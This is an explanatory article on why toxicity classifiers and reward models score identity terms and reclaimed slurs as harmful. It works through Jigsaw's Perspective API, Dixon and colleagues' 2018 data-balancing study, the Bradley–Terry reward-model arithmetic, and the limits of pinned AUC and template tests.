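# Why classifiers and reward models score group names and reclaimed slurs as harmful

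## How a model learns to treat a group name as a sign of harm

Early toxicity classifiers scored the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to be rude, hateful or abusive. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, described the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017, presented in 2018), using a classifier they had trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their explanation, still the usual one, is that "gay" appeared so often in abusive comments that the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

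Researchers have since applied the same explanation to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for both classifiers and reward models, but the results differ.

### Scores, thresholds and false positives

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Publishers use the scores to warn commenters, help moderators review comments and let readers filter out abuse. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Moderation models, which are language models that developers fine-tune to judge whether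 text breaks a content policy, do a similar job.

A score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold above which a site treats a text as toxic. Vasserman's slide deck on Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*, lists three harmless sentences with their scores from a naively trained model. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival opened that day scored 0.82. A statement that being transgender has no bearing on whom someone is attracted to scored 0.52, and a one-line definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

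With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags the first two sentences. Both are false positives, harmless texts that the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless texts that the model flags. With a threshold of 0.9, the model would flag none of the three sentences, but it would also miss more abuse, which raises the false negative rate (the share of harmful texts that the model misses). Because both rates change with the threshold, researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the model ranks every toxic text above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

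Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "transgender" and "Muslim". A model has identity-term bias if it performs differently on texts because of the identity terms they contain. The most direct test is to score a counterfactual pair, which is two texts that are identical except for the identity term, such as "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man". Any difference between the two scores is caused by the term.

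The harm the bias does depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If the site deletes those comments, it becomes hard to discuss topics where people would naturally use the word. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than the rest, which disadvantages people who wrote about something else. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of its use.

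### The arithmetic for "gay"

In the Wikipedia training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and in 0.5% of comments overall. In a held-out sample from the same source, human raters had labelled 9.6% of comments toxic. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the one that matters to a classifier, the chance that a comment is toxic given that it contains the word:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic}) \cdot P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

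About 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the share among all comments. This is our own rough estimate from the published frequencies, which seem to be given to one significant figure. Rounding alone would allow anything from about 44% to 75%.

Classifiers usually combine evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The log-odds that a randomly picked comment is toxic are $\ln(0.096/0.904) \approx -2.2$. For a comment containing "gay", they are $\ln(0.576/0.424) \approx +0.3$. The word's presence therefore raises the log-odds by about 2.5 (again our own arithmetic), which multiplies the odds of toxicity by almost 13.

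The simplest possible classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights together. It would add 2.5 for "gay" wherever the word occurs. In "I am a gay man", the other four words are presumably about as common in friendly comments as in hostile ones, so they contribute roughly nothing. The sentence therefore scores about 0.58, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Those four words would have to contribute about −2.5 in total to bring the score back down to the average.

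If all you know about a comment from this collection is that it contains "gay", then 58% is the right estimate. The mistake is keeping that estimate when the whole sentence is available.

The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which can respond to combinations of words and so could in principle have told "I am a gay man" from an insult. Dixon and colleagues make this point and attribute the failure to the lack of an "error signal". With too few harmless examples, nothing in training required the model to make the distinction. We can roughly estimate how much making it would have improved the model's training results. Of the 127,820 training comments, about 640 contained "gay", and some 270 of those were harmless. Suppose a model gives all 640 a score of 0.58. If it then learned to separate the harmless ones from the toxic ones perfectly, its average training penalty (the cross-entropy,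 which measures how far the scores are from the labels) would fall by about 0.003. A model that gives every comment the same score of 0.096 has an average penalty of about 0.32, so learning what "gay" means in context would remove only around 1% of that penalty. Part of this gain is probably available from other clues, such as an insult elsewhere in the comment, which don't help the model score a short neutral sentence.

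Toxic comments in this collection tended to be shorter than harmless ones, so a model trained on it is more likely to treat a group name as a sign of harm in a five-word comment than in a long one. Some group names are also rare. "Gay" is fairly common, but "transgender" appeared in 0.02% of comments, or about 26 of them, which gives a model very little to learn from.

The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black", which is barely above the average of 9.6% (our own arithmetic). Over-representation in toxic comments therefore predicts a large penalty on "gay" and almost none on "black". If a model trained on these comments penalized "black" heavily, word counts alone wouldn't explain it.

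Slurs are the extreme case, since most of their uses are hostile. But some have been reclaimed, meaning that members of the targeted group use them among themselves or with pride; the n-word, the f-word and the b-word are the usual examples. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, borrow the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to the group, and insular reclamation, which expresses camaraderie within it. The lopsided counts affect how a model scores these words just as they do with "gay", but the remedy is less obvious. A few hundred more harmless sentences could teach a model that "I am a gay man" is fine, but whether a post containing the n-word is friendly often depends on who wrote it and to whom, which the text may not show.

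### What changes in a reward model

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, which developers use to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. This is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, but it's the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down. If the reward model gives lower scores to responses that contain a certain word, training tends to make the language model avoid that word.

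The reward model learns from preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one is marked chosen and the other rejected. Training uses only these marks, so no annotator has to label a response as toxic.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the model sets the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ at

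$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This is the loss used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. In that paper, the difference between two rewards represents the log-odds that a human labeller will prefer one response to the other. Because the loss depends only on these differences, adding 10 to every score would not change it.

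To see what the loss does to a single word, strip the reward model down to one feature. A response gets the score $w$ if it contains the word "gay" and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

- If both responses contain the word, the difference is $w - w = 0$. The loss is $\ln 2$ whatever $w$ is, so the pair has no influence on $w$.
- If neither response contains it, the difference is also 0, and again the pair has no influence.
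- If only one response contains it, the difference is $w$ when that response won and $-w$ when it lost.

Let $p$ be the share of these one-sided pairs in which the response with the word won. Their average loss is

$$L(w) = -p \ln \sigma(w) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-w)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(w) - p$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means $\sigma(w) = p$, or

$$w = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

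If the response with the word wins 20% of the time, the fitted weight is $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.4$, and the model lowers the score of every response that mentions gay people by about 1.4.

A data set could get to 20% through refusals that leave the word out. If a user asks for a joke about gay people, one response might tell a nasty joke that uses the word "gay", and the other might say "I can't help with that". An annotator who cares about harm picks the refusal, so the word appears only in the rejected response. If the refusal had been "I won't make jokes about gay people", the word would be in both responses and its effect would cancel out. Whether the model learns to penalize the word can therefore depend on how the refusals happen to be phrased, which has no counterpart in the Wikipedia case.

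The cancelling also means that overall word counts can mislead in both directions. Suppose "gay" appears only in pairs where both responses contain it and both are abusive. A toxicity classifier trained on those responses would see the word only in toxic text and give it a large weight, while the one-word reward model would learn nothing about it. Now suppose the word is on both sides in 900 pairs and on one side in 100, where it wins 20. It then occurs in 920 chosen responses and 980 rejected ones, which looks almost balanced, but the fitted weight is still −1.4. The weight depends on the imbalance within pairs, so a finding about classifiers may not hold for reward models, and checking whether it does requires counting the one-sided pairs.

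In a real reward model, which is a large neural network, the cancellation is only approximate because the network can also learn how the word interacts with the text around it. This makes the two-sided pairs more useful than they are in the one-word model. For example, a pair in which both responses mention gay people, one with respect and one with contempt, can teach a model to base its score on how the response treats them rather than on the word itself.

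Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this kind of count for style in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They examined 2,500 examples from a widely used preference collection. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the one-feature model, those shares give weights of about +0.6 and +0.2 (our own arithmetic). When the researchers then tested models on pairs that differed mainly in formatting, the models preferred the structured response 89.5% of the time. Some of that increase is expected, because even a small positive weight puts the structured response first when everything else is equal. Likewise, a response containing an identity term with a small negative weight would lose nearly every counterfactual pair. These results are evidence that imbalance within pairs exists and that models learn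 it, but because they concern lists and jargon, they don't show whether "gay" or "Muslim" appears more often in chosen or rejected responses.

Devaluation is the reward-model version of the problem, where an identity term gets a lower score than its meaning in context warrants. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found very low scores for words such as "homosexuals". They thought it likely that identity groups are over-represented in rejected examples, and compared this with earlier findings in hate-speech detection. This is a reasonable guess, but the argument for it has so far relied on analogy. By the derivation above, confirming it would require showing that the word loses most of the pairs in which only one response contains it.

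### Three places a bad score can come from

"The training data was biased" can refer to at least two different problems, and a model that starts from a pretrained language model may have a third. Each problem needs a different fix.

One cause is the choice of training texts. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page about Perspective, reports that an audit found that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and that those labels were correct. The collection lacked enough harmless comments with the same words. The Wikipedia figures fit this description for "gay" but not for "muslim" or "black", so either Perspective's training set was more lopsided than the Wikipedia data or the overall majority hides large differences between words. *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, a page by Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective,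 explains that even if the raters' judgements match the wider population's perfectly, a collection in which every comment mentioning sexuality is an attack will probably produce a model that treats any discussion of sexuality as toxic. Relabelling such a collection would not help, because what it needs is more harmless comments that mention sexuality.

The association can also come from the labels. If annotators have marked harmless examples as harmful, adding more text labelled by the same people would strengthen the association. The Google audit suggests that this was not the main problem for plain identity terms. It's much harder to rule out for reclaimed slurs, because it isn't clear what the right label is. Chance and colleagues asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement within each group was between 0.06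 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random labelling. With only 21 annotators, these estimates are imprecise, but they are low enough to cast doubt on the idea that in-group annotators would supply one correct answer.

The one-word reward model learns a penalty only if annotators lean the same way, for instance by rejecting any response with the f-word in it regardless of who is speaking. Annotators who choose at random push $p$ towards 50% and the weight towards zero, even though they disagree often. Texts and labels can also interact. Conversation AI notes that how toxic a comment seems may depend on the annotator and the topic together.

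The last is pretraining. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers typically build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a component that outputs a score. The weight on a word therefore starts at a value set by pretraining on internet text rather than at zero, and in the one-word model only the one-sided pairs can change it. A rare identity term may have few such pairs, in which case much of the starting value should remain.

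Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested for this kind of inheritance. They trained reward models on identical preference data with identical settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both. None of the tracked words were identity terms, but the same design could test whether the scores of "gay" and "Muslim" change when the base model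 is swapped and the preference data stays fixed.

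## The Wikipedia comment classifier of 2018

### How outsiders found the problem

Jigsaw released Perspective in February 2017 and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). A public demo let anyone type in a sentence and see its score. By August, people were using the demo to look for biases.

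ConceptNet's blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* compares sentences that differ in one word. The classifier gave "Hello, my name is Emily" a 4% likelihood of being toxic, and the same greeting with the name "Shaniqua" 21%. A sentence about going out for Italian food scored 9%, and the same sentence about Mexican food scored 29%. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, and the same sentence about Islam scored 66%.

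The post blamed word2vec, a method that represents each word by numbers learned from the words that often appear near it. An April 2018 update corrects this, since Perspective didn't use word2vec. Perspective's developers had told the blogger that names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because the model's vocabulary lacked them but included typical names of white Americans. If that's right, the usual explanation doesn't cover names. A model can't learn to link a particular name with abuse if it treats the name as an unknown word, though it may link unknown words in general with abuse, since some of them are presumably misspelled insults.

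Wired magazine brought the tool to wider attention that month with a map of internet trolls in the United States. The map used Perspective's scores for 92 million comments and ranked Vermont's commenters as the most toxic. Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian and former director of operations at the discussion site MetaFilter, typed her own sentences into Perspective to see what it counted as toxic. In Vermont Public's *Making Sense Of Data In The News* (2017), West points out that talking about a slur is different from using it against someone. She suggests that Vermonters might simply discuss social justice more than people in New Hampshire do. Wired refused to release its data, so nobody outside the magazine could check this.

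The journalist Violet Blue followed up West's tests in Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), which reported the best-known score, 87% for "I am a gay black woman". Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, give a fuller set of Perspective scores from August 2017. These are the ones for "I am a man" and "I am a woman", with and without adjectives:

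| Added words | "I am a … man" | "I am a … woman" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

(They also list "I am a gay white woman" twice, at 0.78 and 0.80. One of these is probably a misprint for "I am a gay white man".)

"Black" and "white" raised Perspective's scores more than "gay" did, although the word counts from Wikipedia predict a large penalty for "gay" and very little for the other two. One possible reason is that Perspective also learned from other comments, in which the proportions may have been different. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes Perspective's training data as proprietary, with comments from forums such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, so outsiders can't count the words.

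Together, "gay" and "black" raised the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, whereas the simplest classifier would add those effects. On the log-odds scale, adding "gay" to "I am a man" raised the score by about 1.7, and adding "black" raised it by about 2.8. If these effects added, "I am a gay black man" would have scored about 0.95 rather than 0.82 (our own arithmetic).

Words other than identity terms could also produce high scores. In Blue's own tests, "I am a black sex worker" scored 89% and "I am a porn performer" scored 80%, but "People will die if they kill Obamacare" scored 95% without naming any group, presumably mainly because of "die" and "kill". People picked these few sentences by hand, mostly hoping to find errors, so they show that the errors existed but not how common they were.

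Jigsaw told Engadget that it expected false positives while the tool was still learning. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) cites an anonymous source familiar with Jigsaw, who said that comments containing phrases like "I am a gay black woman" are very likely to contain swear words or other offensive language, and that Jigsaw was adding more context to its training data. The source's explanation is the usual one, but it was still untested. Testing it required training data that researchers could count and change.

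### The comments and the word list

Dixon and colleagues used a public collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd-workers had rated the comments, and according to Engadget, ten workers rated each one. The training set had 127,820 comments, and a separate general test set had 31,866.

The researchers listed 51 common identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. Their published table covers 13 words. We calculated the last column below ourselves, and its figures are rough for the rarer words because the published percentages are rounded.

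| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |
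| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The chance that a comment containing a given word is toxic equals the word's ratio multiplied by 9.6%, the share of all comments that are toxic. For "gay", this gives 58%. A word with a ratio below 1 should slightly lower a comment's toxicity score. Based on these ratios, "bisexual" should lead to a lower score than "white".

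The study covers the words in comments, not who wrote them, so its method works even on a site without demographic data on its users. Whether a biased model is also unfair depends on how the site uses the scores. For instance, if moderators review comments in order of score but publish the whole batch at once, a biased order may not harm the commenters.

### Adding harmless passages

To correct the imbalance, the researchers added harmless text containing the over-represented words until the proportions looked normal. Collecting and labelling more harmless comments with these words would have been expensive, so they took passages from Wikipedia's articles and assumed that they were harmless. To check, they had 1,000 passages labelled, and 99.5% were non-toxic.

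How many passages does a word need? Let $N$ be the number of training comments and $\pi$ the share that are toxic. Let $f_{\text{toxic}}$ be the share of toxic comments that contain the word and $f_{\text{all}}$ the share of all comments that do. The word then appears in $f_{\text{toxic}} \, \pi N$ toxic comments. For these to make up only a share $\pi$ of the comments with the word, there must be $f_{\text{toxic}} N$ such comments in total, and there are already $f_{\text{all}} N$. The number to add is the difference:

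$$n = N \, (f_{\text{toxic}} - f_{\text{all}})$$

For "gay", this gives $127{,}820 \times (0.03 - 0.005) \approx 3{,}200$. About 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 370 of them were toxic. Adding 3,200 harmless passages brings the toxic share down to 370 out of roughly 3,840, or 9.6%. The word then carries no information about toxicity, so the simplest classifier would give it a weight of about zero.

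This is our own estimate, and it ignores comment length. Rounding in the "3%" alone means the number could be anywhere from about 2,600 to 3,800. But the formula seems to be right, because summed over all the words in the table that need additions, it gives about 4,900 passages, close to the 4,620 that Dixon and colleagues added. Most of the added passages must therefore have been for a single word.

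The researchers calculated the shortfall of non-toxic examples separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tended to be short and the network was sensitive to length. If all 3,200 new passages had been long, "gay" would have looked balanced across the whole data set, but short comments containing it would have been as disproportionately toxic as before. The network could have learned that the word is harmless in long texts and a sign of toxicity in short ones, so it might still have scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

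The researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, because an improvement after adding the 4,620 targeted passages could have come from more data or from more harmless text in an encyclopedic style. According to the code page, Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the random passages were roughly as long as the targeted ones. The targeted and control models therefore differed mainly in whether the added text contained the over-represented identity terms. The baseline, targeted and control models were all convolutional networks with the same design, and the researchers trained each of them ten times because results vary between training runs.

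### 77,000 artificial sentences

An ordinary test set is almost useless for finding this kind of bias. According to Google's teaching page about Perspective, the model did well on its test data before users discovered the problem. We can see how this might happen from the Wikipedia numbers. If "gay" is as common in the general test set as in the training data, about 160 of the 31,866 comments contain it, and fewer than 70 of those are harmless. Wrongly flagging all the harmless ones would raise a model's overall false positive rate by at most 0.2 percentage points (our arithmetic).

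Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences by putting identity terms into templates. Half were harmless, such as "I am a <identity> person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all <identity>". Every term went into the same sentences, which made this a large-scale test of counterfactual pairs. Real comments don't allow this comparison, because people write different things about different groups.

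The code page also describes a more realistic test, which replaces each identity term in real comments with a random one from the list. If a model does much worse on the altered comments than on the originals, it has probably been relying on the particular terms. A swap can occasionally change what a comment means, but the rest of the comment is still text that a person wrote.

To summarize the errors on the template sentences, the researchers set a threshold for each model at the point where its false positive and false negative rates are equal on the general test set. They then measured how far each term's false positive rate ($FPR_t$) is from the rate on all the template sentences together ($FPR$), and added up the gaps over the set of terms $T$:

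$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |FPR - FPR_t|$$

The false negative equality difference is the same sum for false negative rates ($FNR$):

$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |FNR - FNR_t|$$

Both measures would be zero if a model made errors equally often for every term, however many errors it made. A model that flagged every sentence, for example, would score zero on both.

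These sums depend on the threshold, and many sites use the scores directly to sort comments. AUC doesn't need a threshold, but it can fail to detect the bias. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up model that scores comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The model gives much higher scores to comments with "short", whether they are toxic or harmless. Within each group it still usually ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three. On the three groups combined, the AUC is only 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments score higher than toxic comments with the other two words. The lower AUC is a sign of a problem, but it doesn't identify the word responsible.

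Their solution was pinned AUC. For each term, take a sample of comments with that term, add an equally large sample from the whole collection, and compute the AUC of the mixture. Writing $D$ for all the comments, $D_t$ for those with term $t$ and $s$ for the sampling step:

$$pD_t = s(D_t) + s(D), \quad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|, \qquad pAUC_t = AUC(pD_t)$$

In the example, the pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short", which correctly identifies "short" as the word with the problem. Jigsaw's researchers later replaced this measure because it also depends on the proportion of each group's text that is toxic, which the templates hold constant.

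The pinned AUC equality difference adds up the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the AUC of all the terms combined. This sum can be misleading with only a few terms. In the example, "tall" and "average" each contribute 0.05, while "short" contributes nothing because its pinned AUC happens to equal the combined figure of 0.79 (our arithmetic). The sum shows that the words differ, but not which one the model treats badly. With 51 terms, a few outliers should affect the combined figure much less.

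### What the added passages changed

| Measure | Baseline | Targeted passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, general comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Pinned AUC equality difference | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

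The AUCs are averages over the ten training runs. The equality differences are probably totals over those runs, because each of the 51 terms can add at most 1, so a single model couldn't reach 74. If so, we calculate that a term's false positive rate typically differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points in the baseline and about 10 after the remedy.

The targeted passages cut the false positive differences by 29%, the false negative differences by 16% and the pinned AUC differences by 36%, with almost no loss of performance on general comments. The random passages slightly increased all three differences. *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a smaller comparison, with three training runs per model, that ranks the models in the same order. The sum of squared gaps in pinned AUC, which gives more weight to the terms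 with the largest gaps, was 0.036 for the baseline, 0.016 with the targeted passages and 0.076 with the random ones.

The false negative differences fell even though the researchers had added only harmless text. One likely reason is that a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high catches nearly all the abuse that contains the word, so its false negative rate for that term is unusually low. Bringing those scores closer to the rest would make both kinds of error more even across terms.

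This is better evidence for the usual explanation than a correlation between word counts and scores, because the researchers changed the proportions and the bias fell. But most of the differences remained. Over-representation may cause only part of the bias. Or it may cause nearly all of it, and encyclopedia passages are a poor substitute for the missing comments, since an article about gay rights doesn't contain many sentences that begin with "I am". The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and I think the second is at least as plausible as the first.

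The results for individual terms suggest that word counts don't fully explain the false positives. The charts of false positive rates seem to list the terms from worst to best for the baseline model, starting with "queer", "bisexual", "transgender", "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". "Bisexual" is second, although it was less common in toxic comments than overall. Only about 40 training comments contained it, and perhaps one of those was toxic.

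A possible cause is the way the network represents words. The training code on the Conversation AI page uses GloVe word representations, which, like word2vec's, are learned from other text. These give similar numbers to words used in similar contexts, so "bisexual" is probably close to "gay" and "lesbian". A network that learns to penalize those two would also penalize "bisexual", even without having seen it in abuse. Dixon and colleagues didn't test this. If this explanation is right, balancing "gay" should also help "bisexual", and counting a word's own appearances isn't enough to predict its score. The ConceptNet post would also be partly right about the mechanism, though it concerned a different model.

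### From the research model to Perspective

Jigsaw used similar methods on Perspective itself. Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works, and included one for Perspective. They tested two versions on template sentences that combine identity terms. The first had a low pinned AUC for several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". The fifth, which included Jigsaw's corrections, performed much more evenly across terms. They warn in the card that the test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. They also describe Perspective as unsuitable for fully automated moderation, where a false positive does the most direct harm.

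Hutchinson (2018) acknowledged in *Fairness matters*, a July post on Google's blog, that models like Perspective's might still misread positive uses of "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender". According to the ConceptNet update that spring, the demo simply labelled anything below a certain score "not toxic", and the model had not fundamentally changed. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again for their 2020 paper, they found clear improvements on the sentences from 2017 but also false positives and false negatives in other common uses.

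AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a later test in which "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% and the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. Both words change, so the result doesn't separate race from gender or nationality. A score of 32% would be below most thresholds but would still affect a site that sorts comments by score.

Jigsaw's own later results varied by test. Vasserman's slides show a clear improvement between the first and sixth versions of Perspective on template sentences, but "mixed results" on real comments. The bias was worse for short comments, where it shrank but did not disappear.

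### How much the templates can show

Template sentences are short and artificial, and their exact wording matters a lot. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates from a newer version of the set and wrote 43 variants with similar meanings. For example, they changed "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" to "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". Language-processing experts reviewed the variants. The researchers then tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after training it further on the Wikipedia comments.

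With the new wording, the false positive equality difference fell 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and the false negative equality difference rose 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. Rewording the test sentences therefore changed the measured false positive bias by almost as much as the 4,620 added passages had. Dixon and colleagues compared all three models on the same sentences, so this doesn't cancel their result, but the size of the improvement, and possibly even the ranking of the models, could be different with other templates. Seshadri and colleagues tested only one toxicity model, so their results don't show whether adding the passages would still reduce the measured bias on the reworded sentences.

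Results also differed widely between templates, but the overall figures largely reflect one template, which supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences. On the original wording, the false positive equality difference was 19.2 for a template beginning "You are" and 1.96 for a template built on "I am" and "I hate".

The 2018 study was also limited by its older type of network, and the same experiment used a newer one, RoBERTa. Its false positive equality difference was 7.69, close to the baseline's 74.13 divided by ten runs, or 7.41. RoBERTa had already learned from far more text before it was trained on the Wikipedia comments, which might have helped it handle sentences like "I am a gay man" better. The comparison is rough because the sentences, terms and thresholds differed, but it gives no sign that a better network solves the problem when trained on the same lopsided comments.

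The remedy and the test both rely on a fixed list of words. If the researchers overlook a group, they neither balance its terms nor put them into templates. Words with several meanings are even harder to handle, because harmless passages containing "black" or "white" often refer to colours rather than people. Dixon and colleagues wanted future methods to find the affected terms automatically and to depend less on individual words.

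They also didn't test how their model handles reclaimed slurs. The closest term on the list is "queer", which many people now use with pride and which seems to have had the highest false positive rate in the baseline. But in the templates it is an ordinary group name, so "I am queer" is labeled harmless and "I hate all queer people" toxic. Adding text from Wikipedia articles would also be a problem for the n-word, because the articles mostly mention the word to discuss it, which West distinguishes from using it. Thousands of such passages could teach a model that discussing the n-word is harmless, but they contain few examples of friends using it with each other. Knowing who is speaking might help a model judge those uses, but Perspective ignored a user's history for privacy reasons.

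## The Civil Comments dataset and better measures of bias

### The trouble with pinned AUC

Template sentences are artificial, and they miss the many ways people mention a group without using an identity term, as in a comment about "same-sex marriage". For these reasons Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, moved Jigsaw's tests to real comments. Pinned AUC, the measure the team had introduced a year earlier, turned out to be unsuitable for real comments.

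The team explained why in a short companion note, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). In the mixture that pinned AUC uses, let $D_g^-$ and $D_g^+$ be the harmless and toxic comments from the half that mentions group $g$, and $D^-$ and $D^+$ those from the other half, the background of comments in general. Let $A(X, Y)$ be the AUC for the harmless comments in $X$ and the toxic ones in $Y$. Pinned AUC is then a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs:

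$$pAUC_g = \frac{|D^-||D^+|\,A(D^-,D^+) + |D_g^-||D_g^+|\,A(D_g^-,D_g^+) + |D^-||D_g^+|\,A(D^-,D_g^+) + |D_g^-||D^+|\,A(D_g^-,D^+)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of harmless–toxic pairs. In the templates, half the sentences for each term are toxic, so each of the four parts has a weight of 25%. Any other proportions would change the weights, and therefore the result, even if the model stayed the same.

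To demonstrate this, the team deleted a random half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay", which left 1,136 of 1,514 sentences, about two thirds of them toxic. For the first version of Perspective, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 (an average over 100 random deletions). The model looked less biased because the test had fewer of the sentences that could reveal its bias. $A(D_g^-,D^+)$, the part of the pinned AUC that exposes false positives, compares harmless "gay" sentences with toxic sentences in general. It was only 0.57, far below the other three parts. The deletion cut its weight from 25% to 17%, which should raise the pinned AUC to about 0.90 (our own arithmetic), close to the measured 0.91.

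The distortion is worse in real data. In the comments described below, 28% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. At those rates, the part of pinned AUC that reveals false positives would have a weight of only about 10% (again our arithmetic). Pinned AUC would therefore be least sensitive to false positives for the groups that receive the most abuse.

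### Comments from about fifty news sites

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. Nieman Lab reported that users had to judge whether other people's comments were civil, and then their own, before they could post. According to TensorFlow's page on the dataset, the company shut down in 2017 and left a public archive of comments posted from 2015 to 2017 on roughly 50 English-language sites. The self-rating step probably discouraged some of the crudest abuse, so the archive may be milder than an ordinary comment section.

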